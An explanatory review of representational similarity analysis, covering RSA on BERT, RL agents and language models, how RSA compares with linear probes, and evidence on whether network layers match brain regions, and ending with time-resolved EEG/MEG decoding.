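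In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) used RSA to test whether BERT's representation of a verb reflects the verb's subject more than a closer noun. In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", for example, the subject of "are" is "doctors", although "cars" is closer. They compared BERT's activation patterns for the verb across many such sentences with one hypothesis built from the subjects and another built from the nearby nouns. The subject hypothesis scored 0.524, the nearby-noun hypothesis 0.478, and a hypothesis built from random nouns that weren't in the sentences 0.440. Every hypothesis also included the verb itself, which partly explains why all three scores are high, so only the differences between them are informative.

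Their second experiment separated grammar from word order. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the second noun, but "him" in the same position would refer to the first. BERT's pattern for the pronoun matched the correct noun better in both cases, although the margins were small (0.717 to 0.696 and 0.726 to 0.715).

### Task symmetries in reinforcement learning

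In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and learns from the rewards that follow. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) tested whether two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, lead to different representations of the same task. DQN learns to estimate each action's value, which is the future reward it should bring, and picks the action with the highest value. PPO adjusts the choice of actions directly and estimates values only to make training more stable.

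They tested two hypotheses about which states a network represents alike. The first concerns symmetries of the task. Imagine a grid of two by two squares with the goal at the top right. If one flips the grid along the diagonal that runs through the goal, and swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", the task is unchanged. The top-left and bottom-right squares are therefore equivalent. Formally, a symmetry g must preserve the probability P of every move and the reward r for every action:

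P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

Here s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. Halvagal and colleagues call this MDP symmetry, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such tasks. The second hypothesis is policy symmetry, in which two states are equivalent if they have the same best action. The top-left and bottom-right squares are not equivalent by this definition, because the best action is "right" in one and "up" in the other.

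The main task was a maze with six two-way choices between the start and the goal. The DQN and PPO networks, which were identical except for their output layers, saw the maze as a picture from above, and both learned to solve it. Halvagal and colleagues then recorded the networks' activations for every state. For each hypothesis, they compared the average cosine similarity over pairs of states that are equivalent under that hypothesis with the average over all pairs. A higher average for the equivalent pairs corresponds to a positive correlation with a hypothesis RDM of zeros and ones.

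In the DQN network, MDP-symmetric states had similar activation patterns, while states that shared a best action were not much more alike than average. The PPO network showed the opposite. Overlap between the two hypotheses can't explain this. Only 2.4% of pairs were MDP-symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Although 62% of the MDP-symmetric pairs also shared a best action, only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were MDP-symmetric. These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.11 between the two hypothesis RDMs.

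DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from its current behaviour. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. SARSA's representations resembled DQN's on a smaller maze, which suggests that the training objective affects representations more than the source of the data does.

A third possibility is that the network encodes only how far each state is from the goal. Halvagal and colleagues explain DQN's result by its need to represent value, and MDP-symmetric states in this maze have equal value. Some states are equally far from the goal without being symmetric, so a regression that includes both an RDM of differences in value and the symmetry RDM could help to separate the two explanations.

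The results were less clear in other tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both networks grouped states by action, but only the DQN network gave mirror-image states similar patterns. DQN also showed weak mirror symmetry in the video game Pong. Training on one Atari game before another improved DQN's final score on the second game in five of six pairings, compared with one of six for PPO. Many of these differences were small relative to the variation in scores, and they don't show that the symmetry caused the better transfer.

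Halvagal and colleagues also described a small version of the maze in words to Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model. States with the same best action had similar patterns in all six formats they tried. The patterns clearly reflected MDP symmetry when the prompt drew the maze as a tree of text characters, but did not when it listed the same connections in random order. Because MDP-symmetric states are always at the same depth in the tree, the baseline here was pairs of states at the same depth, which is stricter than using the average pair.

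### Recent work on language models

Researchers also use hypothesis RDMs to follow language models through training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) does this for the patterns that represent individual words before context is added. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) tracks two rival hypotheses about whole contexts. One puts two contexts close together if they call for similar kinds of word, such as small inanimate nouns. The other is based only on the correct next word, and puts all contexts with different next words equally far apart.

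RSA can also compare two sets of concepts within a single model. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, arranges words for states of water in the same way as temperatures. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over texts that didn't. They then took the difference between pairs of concepts, such as icy water and boiling water, and matched it with the difference between the corresponding temperatures, 1 °C and 100 °C. This gave 49 differences for water and 49 for temperature, and an RDM for each set showed how much its differences varied in direction.

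The two RDMs had a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures still gave an average of 0.31, because two differences that share a concept are similar whatever the labels. Half of the raw score was therefore an artefact of the method, and the rest was well beyond chance (p ≤ 0.0002). But random reassignment destroys the order of the temperatures, so this test alone can't show whether the match is specific to temperature or would also appear with another ordered scale.

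Cowley and colleagues also examined the same concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features in a large set. Researchers use SAEs because many of the features have a recognizable meaning. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features, so a search for shared features would have found no connection between them, even though the two sets of concepts had similar arrangements.

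Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different models have no shared numbering of features, so an analyst can't match their features by number. The analyst can instead pair features that respond to the same text, or avoid pairing by giving both SAEs the same texts and comparing the resulting representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs). *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) applies the second approach to emotion concepts instead of SAE features. It extracts a vector for each of 21 emotions from 12 small models, builds one RDM per model, and correlates every pair of RDMs. Cosine similarities in language models are often all high, and the paper notes that linearly rescaling each RDM can't correct for this because it doesn't change the correlations.

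### RSA and linear probes

Linear probing decodes a property from a layer with a linear classifier or regression. A probe uses only a single direction that predicts the property, whereas RSA with a hypothesis RDM uses the full distances between patterns, to which every direction contributes in proportion to its variance.

Chrupała and Alishahi compared the two methods on small recurrent networks that read arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). They trained one network to compute the value of the expression, another to report how deeply its brackets were nested, and a third to rewrite it with the operators in front. The table gives the correlation for each property.

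| Network | Value, probe | Value, RSA | Depth, probe | Depth, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Trained on depth | −0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Trained to rewrite | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

In the network trained on value, a probe could still predict depth quite well (0.70), so the information was present, but depth had almost no influence on the overall distances (0.05).

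A probe can also score high on information that training didn't produce. One predicted depth at 0.80 from the untrained network, probably because deeper expressions are also longer. RSA needs an untrained baseline too. With a hypothesis based on shared syntax, the untrained network scored −0.33 and the rewriting network 0.53, a difference of 0.86 that the trained network's score alone would not show.

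Probes are also poor at showing which property a pattern reflects most, and RSA is better suited to that question. Lepori and McCoy noted that probes can recover several grammatical features of a sentence from the pattern for any of its words, so success with each feature doesn't show how the features rank.

A simple case shows how large the gap between the methods can be. Suppose a layer encodes several independent yes-or-no properties, each along its own perpendicular direction, and both answers are equally common. If property k accounts for a share s_k of the variance, then with many stimuli the correlation between its hypothesis RDM and the layer's squared Euclidean distances is

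r_k = s_k / √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

If a layer encodes two properties and one has ten times the variance of the other, its RSA correlation is 0.995 with the higher-variance property and 0.10 with the other. Without noise, a probe would read both perfectly.

### Why some features dominate

Differences of this size occur in trained networks even when both properties matter equally for the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to output the value of one particular input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. After training, the networks did both perfectly on new lists.

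In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. With only the two largest principal components kept, accuracy remained perfect on the easy question but was at chance on the hard one. Yet when Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction for the hard feature, the network's answers to the hard question flipped, so the network used that feature.

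The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because a complicated feature can be computed in several ways. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which produce different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs.

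The variance a feature explains also depends on how common it is in training and, in transformers, on its position in the output. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, and transformer features that came earlier in the output explained more variance than later ones. Easier features didn't always explain more variance than harder ones. In image networks with residual connections, shape explained more variance than colour in one task, although colour was easier to learn, and under a common combination of training settings, hard features explained slightly more variance than easy ones.

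These biases can make RSA wrong about which networks are most similar. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance made little difference. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that a new measure alone could solve the problem. Giving every direction equal weight would amplify noise, since most directions in such a layer have no effect on the output. SAEs may have the same bias, because their training favors reconstructing the parts of the activations with the most variance.

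A low RSA score is therefore not evidence that a layer lacks a property, because a few stronger features may determine most of the distances even if the layer encodes the property and the network depends on it. A probe is the obvious next test, but its failure wouldn't be conclusive either. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built that way would use information that no linear probe could read. Such encryption is too slow for most practical purposes, so trained networks are unlikely to resemble it closely, but the example means we can't assume in general that information is absent just because a probe can't read it.

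If the analyst knows which feature dominates, RSA can still detect a weaker one. The simplest method is to compare only stimuli that share the same value of the dominant feature, which removes its contribution to the distances. A partial correlation that controls for the dominant feature's RDM has much the same effect. With two features whose variances differ tenfold, either method would raise the weaker feature's correlation from 0.10 to 1. Real layers contain other variation, so the gain would be smaller. The analyst also has to think of the weaker feature before testing for it.

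## Do network layers match brain regions?

An analyst can also replace the hypothesis RDM with the RDM of a brain region and look for the network layer that matches it best. For vision, researchers have usually found that early layers match early visual areas and late layers match late ones. Many took this as a sign that the brain recognizes objects in much the same sequence of steps as an image classifier. Later studies have mostly confirmed the order of the matches, but they have also shown that it is weak evidence for this similarity.

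### The original finding

These areas make up the ventral stream, the pathway through visual cortex that supports object recognition. It runs from V1 through V2, V3 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as edges, in small parts of the visual field. Neurons further along respond to more complex features and to larger parts of the visual field. The layers of a convolutional image classifier show a similar progression, even though the classifier isn't trained on brain data.

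In 2014, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compared 37 model representations with recordings from human and monkey IT. These included seven layers of AlexNet, and each successive layer explained more of the human IT geometry. Layers 6 and 7 came close to the noise ceiling. Older vision models not trained on category labels did worse. Several grouped the human faces, which looked alike in these photographs, but none clustered human and animal faces together the way IT does.

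The model that reached the noise ceiling in this study was an extended version of AlexNet. The researchers trained three classifiers on layer 7, for animate objects, faces and bodies, and combined their outputs with the network's layers in proportions fitted to IT. The late layers evidently contained useful information about these categories but emphasized it less than IT does.

Daniel Yamins and colleagues in 2014, and Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven in 2015, reported related results with other methods. According to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, early layers predict V1 well, intermediate layers are best for V4, and the top hidden layers predict IT. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used RSA and fMRI and found a similar order. Low layers matched only the back of the brain, while high layers matched areas further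 forward. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* also found this order in electrode recordings from macaques, where a network's third pooling layer predicted V4 best and the best layer for IT was two blocks of layers later.

### How close is the match?

The layer that best matches a brain region may still match it poorly. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) examined how much a network's design, its training and its fitting to brain data each contribute to the match. They used nine image classifiers with between 8 and 201 layers, and fMRI recordings from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures.

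The networks explained about 12% of the explainable variance in IT before any training or fitting. Training on object recognition raised this to about 20%. Storrs and colleagues then reweighted the features of each layer, combined the layers, and tested the result on people and pictures not used for the fit. With this fitting, the trained networks explained 48% on average, and three of the nine predicted a person's IT responses about as well as other people's responses did.

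After fitting, the networks differed from each other no more than the human participants did. Neither a network's depth nor its classification accuracy predicted how well it matched IT. A good match with IT is therefore weak evidence that one of these designs is more like the brain than another.

The order of the layers also depended on fitting. Storrs and colleagues located the layer that best matched each region, as a fraction of the network's depth:

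| Trained networks | Best depth for V1 | Best depth for IT |
|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| After fitting | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Before fitting, there was no evidence that IT matched later layers than V1 did. Late layers seem to contain features that match IT, but in the wrong proportions, so the match doesn't appear in their raw distances.

The order in which a network's layers match brain regions also depends on training, not just on its having layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many visual tasks. V4 usually matched a later layer than V1, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and for a few of the training tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaw puzzles.

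Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, did find the order without any fitting. They compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI data from three experiments in which people viewed blocks of pictures from the same category. For each participant, they found the layer that best matched each of six visual regions, and tested whether the layer number rose from V1 to the higher areas. For ordinary photographs, it rose significantly in 10, 13 and 8 of the 14 networks in the three experiments. Averaging responses over whole blocks gives a cleaner signal than measuring responses to single pictures, which may be why the order was easier to see here than in the study by Storrs and colleagues.

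To measure how much of each region's geometry the best layer captured, they then divided the layer's correlation with the region by the lower bound of the noise ceiling and squared the result. With a correlation of 0.62 and a lower bound of 0.80, for example, a layer would capture 60% of the explainable variance. For photographs, a few networks captured all the explainable variance in V1 to V3. In the higher object areas, which many researchers regard as the human counterpart of monkey IT, no network captured more than about 60%.

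Some of the differences in the higher areas were easy to see. For instance, the representations of faces and bodies were far apart in the brain but next to each other in the networks' late layers. Training a network on pictures with altered textures made it rely more on shape but brought it no closer to the brain. CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the visual system, was no closer either.

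The networks matched the brain less well for artificial objects. None fully captured even V1 and V2, though some had done so for photographs. This is surprising, because early visual areas respond to simple features that both kinds of picture contain. The networks had never trained on such shapes, but Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam point out that a good model of vision should handle unfamiliar pictures as the brain does.

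These results come from small samples, with 6 or 10 participants per experiment and only 28 distances among eight categories. The tests generalized across participants but not across categories. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also didn't reweight the features in each layer, so some of the missing 40% in the higher areas may reflect features in the wrong proportions, which Storrs and colleagues could correct by fitting weights. It is unclear whether weights fitted to photographs would also work for artificial objects.

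### A disagreement about hearing

If the order reflected a general principle of how cortex works, it should also appear in hearing, but the evidence there is mixed. In 2021, researchers compared convolutional networks with high-resolution fMRI recordings of the auditory pathway, from subcortical structures to the cortex, in people listening to speech. Every region best matched the same layer, the first fully connected one, which lies between the general-purpose middle layers and the task-specific final layers.

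Trained networks resembled the brain more than untrained ones did, and networks that were better at recognizing speech resembled it more. But there was no evidence that these networks and the brain share a hierarchy.

*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reached the opposite conclusion about most of the models it tested. Middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deep layers best predicted the areas beyond it. Differences in the sounds, networks and brain regions could all contribute to the disagreement. Regions that all respond strongly to speech might match the same layer, even if they would match different layers for a wider range of sounds.

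### Predicting the brain without a hierarchy

St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, asked whether a model needs a hierarchy to predict activity in visual areas accurately. They trained networks on brain recordings instead of using a network trained to classify objects. The recordings came from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes.

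One network had a single chain of layers and learned to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The other had a separate branch for each area, and each branch learned without data from the other areas. In both, the prediction for a voxel could draw on layers throughout the depth of the chain or branch, so both networks were free to learn a hierarchy. St-Yves and colleagues distinguished three meanings of the word:

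| Kind of hierarchy | Meaning | Single chain | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Later areas need more processing steps | Yes | No |
| Entailment | A model of a later area must contain what a model of an earlier area needs | Yes | No |
| Integration | Later areas respond to larger parts of the picture | Yes | Yes |

One test for a compositional hierarchy measured how much of the prediction depended on the lower half of the layers alone. In the single chain, this share fell from roughly 60% for V1 to 30% for V4, which is the familiar order. In the separate branches, it was about 75% for V1 to V3 and over 90% for V4, so the prediction for V4 relied most on the lower layers even though V4 is the latest of the four areas.

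To test for entailment, the researchers froze a network trained on one area and trained only a new readout to predict another area. In a strict hierarchy, a network trained on V4 should also predict V1 well, since it has to compute V1's features along the way, but a network trained on V1 should fail to predict V4. An index of this asymmetry, where 1 means strict entailment and 0 means none, was 0.9 for the single chain and 0.3 for the separate branches.

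Yet the two networks predicted brain activity about equally well. Their accuracy was similar in V1 to V3, and the network with separate branches was more accurate for 68% of the voxels in V4. This level of accuracy therefore did not require a hierarchy of processing steps.

St-Yves and colleagues also suggest why networks with a single chain of layers show the order. In such a network, units in deeper layers receive input from a larger part of the picture. V4 responds to larger parts of the picture than V1, so a model of V4 will tend to draw on deeper layers, whether or not V4's features take more steps to compute. Part of the match between layers and brain areas could therefore come from the size of these parts.

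But the result doesn't show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. Depending on the person and the area, the brain-trained models explained 37% to 78% of the explainable variance, and a hierarchy might matter for the rest. The separate branches are also wrong as a model of anatomy. Deleting the V1 branch would leave the other three unchanged, whereas inactivating V1 in a real brain greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4.

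Training models on earlier visual areas can also improve their predictions of higher ones, though it isn't essential. *High-Level Visual Encoding Model Framework with Hierarchical Ventral Stream-Optimized Neural Networks* trained models on low-level visual areas first and then on higher ones, and these models predicted V4 and the lateral occipital area better than control models did. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* did not use the earlier areas and trained a separate network from scratch for each of four higher regions, including one that responds strongly to faces and another to bodies.

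### Driving a network with brain activity

RSA and encoding models both measure shared variance, the part of a brain response that varies along with a network's activity. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) argued that shared variance can't establish that a layer and a region do the same job, because much of it may be unrelated to the task. They looked instead for task-relevant variance, brain activity that can make the network give the right answer.

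RSA and a linear map can favor different layers, because the features with the most variance dominate an RDM. If a region's activity depends mostly on low-level features of the picture and only slightly on its category, RSA will tend to match the region to an early layer. But a linear map from the region's activity could amplify the category signal enough to predict a late layer's activity.

Sexton and Love's test replaces the activity of one network layer with brain activity. Let g(x) be the activity at the chosen layer for picture x, and let g′ stand for all the layers after it, so that the network's normal output is g′(g(x)). If r is the brain's response to the same picture, the output becomes

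g′(Wr)

The matrix W is a linear translation from brain activity, r, to the layer's activity for a picture x, g(x). W was fitted on one set of pictures to bring Wr as close as possible to g(x), then tested on others. If a monkey's V4 corresponds to the chosen layer, V4 activity recorded while the monkey looks at a car, translated by W and put into that layer, should make the network answer "car", although the network never receives the picture.

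The network was VGG-16, and the data came from three existing studies. Two were human fMRI studies, one with 1,916 photographs from 958 classes and the other with 1,200 from 150 classes. In both, activity from every visual region, even V1, could drive the network to classify better than chance, and did so best at a late layer.

Standard classifiers trained directly on the fMRI data performed at chance, since there were very few examples of each class. VGG-16 did better because it had already learned from a million photographs how to tell the classes apart. The translation even worked for new categories. For example, after learning W without any pictures of horses, the researchers could feed in brain activity from a person viewing a horse and still get useful classifications.

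The third dataset came from electrodes in V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of 64 objects. The objects didn't fit the network's classes well, so Sexton and Love compared the network's output for each image with its output when driven by brain activity. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are identical. Activity from both V4 and IT worked best at late layers. But when they applied a standard encoding model to the same recordings, they found the usual order, so the data alone can't explain the different result.

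### Were the recordings good enough?

The recordings may have been too poor to drive an early layer. Early layers contain much fine detail, whereas a late layer mainly needs rough information about what the object is, so a noisy recording from V1 might be enough only for the late layer. Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims that V1 corresponds to an early layer needs recordings that carry this detail. That is a fair requirement for that claim, but recordings that lack the detail don't show that V1 works like a late layer.

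They also checked whether the method favours late layers by replacing the brain data with the pictures' pixel data, reduced to 1,200 numbers per picture. The earliest layers then worked best, so the method can identify an early layer when the data contain enough detail. However, pixel data have no measurement noise, while the fMRI data came from single presentations of each picture, so the control doesn't show whether the method favours late layers when the recordings are noisy.

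Sexton and Love tested whether small errors at an early layer grow as they pass through the rest of the network. They added random noise to individual layers, and later layers removed much of it. But the errors of a fitted translation are more systematic than random noise, so the network may not correct them as well. Sexton and Love also point out that the large number of units in an early layer doesn't by itself make the fit harder, because each unit has its own regression from the brain data.

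The monkey data are the best evidence against these objections, because electrodes measure neural activity more directly than fMRI and the responses are averaged over repeated presentations. But the data cover only the places the electrodes reached and don't include V1.

### Feedback from IT to V4

Sexton and Love proposed that early areas receive category information from later ones through the brain's long-range feedback connections from IT. On this account, a picture first produces activity that travels from V4 to IT, IT identifies the object, and feedback then carries this information to V4. Most of V4's activity would still reflect low-level features, which would explain why methods based on shared variance match it with earlier layers.

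They tested this on the monkey recordings in 10-millisecond steps, using Granger causality. This method tests whether one signal's past helps predict a second signal better than the second signal's own past does alone. If IT's recent activity improves the prediction of V4's next value, IT is said to drive V4 in this statistical sense.

For spike counts, V4 drove IT first, as expected from the initial wave. For task-relevant information, measured by how closely the brain-driven output matched the normal one, IT drove V4 first. Influence later ran in both directions in both analyses. The feedback account predicts this reversal of the initial order between the two analyses, which a purely feedforward hierarchy would not easily produce.

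Granger causality can't rule out a third area that sends the same information to IT first and to V4 slightly later. The timing evidence covers only V4. The evidence for V1 comes from fMRI, which is too slow to separate the initial response from feedback. Part of V1's success could also come from low-level features that happen to differ between categories, such as the colours and textures typical of animals.

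### Newer evidence

Later work has continued to find that layers and brain regions match in relative order. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* used RSA to compare fMRI patterns throughout visual cortex with a version of AlexNet trained on everyday objects. Early visual cortex best matched early layers, and higher areas best matched progressively later ones. Researchers have reported similar orders for video and text. *STSBench*, a dataset of neural recordings, treats the order as established for the ventral stream but notes that far fewer studies have used natural scenes to examine the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway. One such study concluded that this pathway is optimized for estimating one's own motion, so the layers of an object classifier may be a poor guide to it.

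The stricter idea, that each area contains features of only one level of complexity, has less support. The study that found the order with AlexNet also reports, as its main result, that early visual cortex signals violations of expectations about high-level features. This is hard to explain without feedback, and fits Sexton and Love's account. Simple features also persist in late areas. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that the orientation of a stimulus can be decoded from every stage of the macaque ventral stream, including IT, and that the top layers of convolutional networks also contain units that respond to orientation. A late layer and a late area can therefore share low-level features as well as high-level ones.

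Storrs, Xu, St-Yves, Sexton and their colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Testing vision transformers, which many multimodal models use to process pictures, could help to explain where the order comes from, because Raghu and colleagues found that even a transformer's early layers can combine information from the whole picture. The order should be weaker in transformers if it comes mainly from deeper layers drawing on larger parts of the picture, and about as strong if it comes from the complexity of the features.

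## How does time-resolved decoding work?

Feedback can change the activity of a visual area within a fraction of a second, so researchers need EEG or MEG to follow it. Time-resolved decoding is a common way to analyse these signals. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish stimuli using the signals at one moment after stimulus onset, tests it on held-out trials, and repeats this for every other moment to get a curve of accuracy over time. If the classifier is trained on each pair of stimuli separately, the pairwise accuracies also form an RDM for every moment.

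### From the recording to a classifier

The analyst first cuts the continuous recording into trials aligned to stimulus onset, usually starting 100 or 200 milliseconds before it. If the stimuli come in random order, the brain can't yet carry information about the next one, so successful decoding before onset suggests an error. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) demonstrated this with MEG data from 20 people who viewed pictures of animate and inanimate objects. A classifier tested on its own training data seemed to succeed before the pictures appeared.

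Single trials are noisy, so analysts often average a few trials of the same stimulus into a pseudo-trial. Averaging k trials divides the noise by √k. Suppose the typical patterns for two stimuli are a distance d apart, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d√k / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With d = 1, accuracy is 69% for single trials, 84% for averages of 4 and 98% for averages of 16. The brain responses are the same in all three cases, so accuracies from studies with different amounts of averaging aren't comparable.

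Averaging also leaves fewer examples for training and testing. Grootswagers and colleagues had 32 trials per picture and chose to average them in groups of 4, which left 8 pseudo-trials per picture. The gains from averaging diminished as the groups got larger.

Neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same noise, so a classifier can combine their signals to reduce it. Suppose sensor 1 records +1 for a dog and −1 for a car, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, while sensor 2 records only that noise. A classifier that uses sensor 1 alone would be about 58% accurate. Subtracting sensor 2 from sensor 1 removes the noise and raises accuracy to 100%.

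Multivariate noise normalization makes this kind of correction for all the sensors together. The analyst estimates the noise covariance matrix Σ from how trials of the same stimulus differ from their average, then transforms each pattern x:

x* = Σ^(−1/2) x

The ordinary Euclidean distance between two transformed patterns equals the Mahalanobis distance between the original ones.

Lee Masson and Isik (2023), in *Rapid Processing of Observed Touch through Social Perceptual Brain Regions*, combined all these steps. They recorded EEG while participants watched 75 half-second videos of people touching each other or objects. Participants usually saw each video 15 times. The researchers randomly split each person's trials into two halves, averaged six to eight trials of each video into a pseudo-trial, and normalized the noise. At each time point, they trained a linear classifier for each of the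 2,775 pairs of videos on one half and tested it on the other. They did this ten times and averaged the accuracies.

A classifier trained to tell animate from inanimate objects can succeed by learning what each picture looks like, rather than what distinguishes the two categories, if it is tested on the same pictures. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore tested classifiers only on pictures that were not used in training. This lowered accuracy mainly at early time points, when responses depend most on simple visual features.

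### A sequence of RDMs

As in the earlier example with four images, a classifier's accuracy for a pair of stimuli can serve as their dissimilarity. These invented accuracies are for three objects at three moments:

| Pair | 50 ms before onset | 100 ms after | 200 ms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange and ball | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| orange and banana | 50% | 85% | 65% |
| ball and banana | 50% | 80% | 80% |

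Each column is the upper triangle of an RDM. Average accuracy is 75% at both 100 and 200 milliseconds, so a curve of the average would show no change between them. But the two round objects are closest at 100 milliseconds and the two fruits are closest at 200, which suggests that the representation groups objects first by shape and later by category.

Grootswagers and colleagues found that a hypothesis RDM based on the objects' silhouettes fitted their MEG data best early on, and one based on whether the objects were animate fitted best later. Lee Masson and Isik found that visual features of their videos matched the EEG from about 90 milliseconds, and social and emotional features from about 150.

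A full sequence of RDMs takes a lot of computation. The MEG analysis in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* runs from 100 milliseconds before onset to 1,000 milliseconds after it and requires about 7.6 million pairwise comparisons per participant. Researchers interested in one period can average the RDMs within it, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did for 175 to 225 milliseconds in *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes*. Averaging reduces noise but hides any change within the window.

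The classifier can also choose among all the categories at once. In *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG from ten people who each saw 72 photographs 72 times. The photographs came from six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, fruit and vegetables, and man-made objects. The researchers classified single trials using 80-millisecond windows of the EEG. With six categories, chance accuracy was 16.7%.

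| Window after onset | Six-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–80 ms | 17.0% |
| 48–128 ms | 21.7% |
| 144–224 ms | 39.1% |
| Entire response, 0–496 ms | 40.7% |

The classifier was almost as accurate with the best single time window as with the entire response. With the entire response, it was most accurate for human faces (63%) and often confused the two inanimate categories.

Kaneshiro and colleagues built their RDMs from these confusions. If C_ij is the share of trials from category i that the classifier assigned to category j, the distance is

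D_ij = 1 − √[(C_ij / C_ii) × (C_ji / C_jj)]

For example, suppose the classifier labels 60% of faces correctly and 10% as bodies, and labels 40% of bodies correctly and 8% as faces. The distance between faces and bodies is then 0.82. Unlike a pairwise accuracy, this distance depends on which other categories are included, since the classifier could mislabel some faces as a new, similar category instead of as bodies.

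The classifier easily separated faces from objects (81% accuracy, with chance at 50%) but had difficulty telling faces from one another. It picked the right face out of 12 in 18% of trials, compared with 29% for the 12 man-made objects, with chance at 8% for both.

### Accuracy or a continuous distance?

According to *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, one reason to use a classifier is that it selects informative sensors automatically, even though different sensors are informative at different times. A simple correlation distance gives noisy sensors as much influence as good ones. But accuracy can't rise above 100%, so it loses information about pairs that are far apart. The formula for accuracy gives these values, with d now measured after any averaging:

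| Distance d | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 8 | over 99.99% |

Increasing the distance between a pair from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to accuracy, but increasing it from 4 to 8 adds only about 2. With 20 test trials, a pair at distance 4 would score exactly 100% about 63% of the time, making it indistinguishable from a pair at distance 8. Near 100%, averaging more trials turns real differences into ties. Grootswagers and colleagues say that averaging doesn't affect comparisons with model RDMs because it scales all the accuracies similarly, but that can't be true in this range.

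Accuracy also loses information below the ceiling, because a barely correct classification counts the same as a clear one. Partly for this reason, continuous distances were substantially more reliable than accuracy in the simulations and four fMRI datasets in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*. Noise normalization improved every measure. These fMRI results may not carry over fully to EEG or MEG, but both problems with accuracy apply to any recording, and the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance avoids them.

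### Temporal generalization

Decoding accuracy can stay high from 100 to 400 milliseconds whether the brain holds one pattern of activity throughout or passes through several. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes how to distinguish the two by training a classifier at one moment and testing it at all the others. The results form a square matrix with training times along one side and test times along the other. Its diagonal is the ordinary decoding curve.

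Suppose classifiers trained and tested at the same moment always score 80%. The classifier trained at 100 milliseconds could still give very different results later on:

| What happens to the neural code | Tested at 100 ms | Tested at 200 ms | Tested at 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sustained | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It passes and others follow | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| It passes and returns | 80% | 50% | 80% |
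| It passes and returns reversed | 80% | 50% | 20% |

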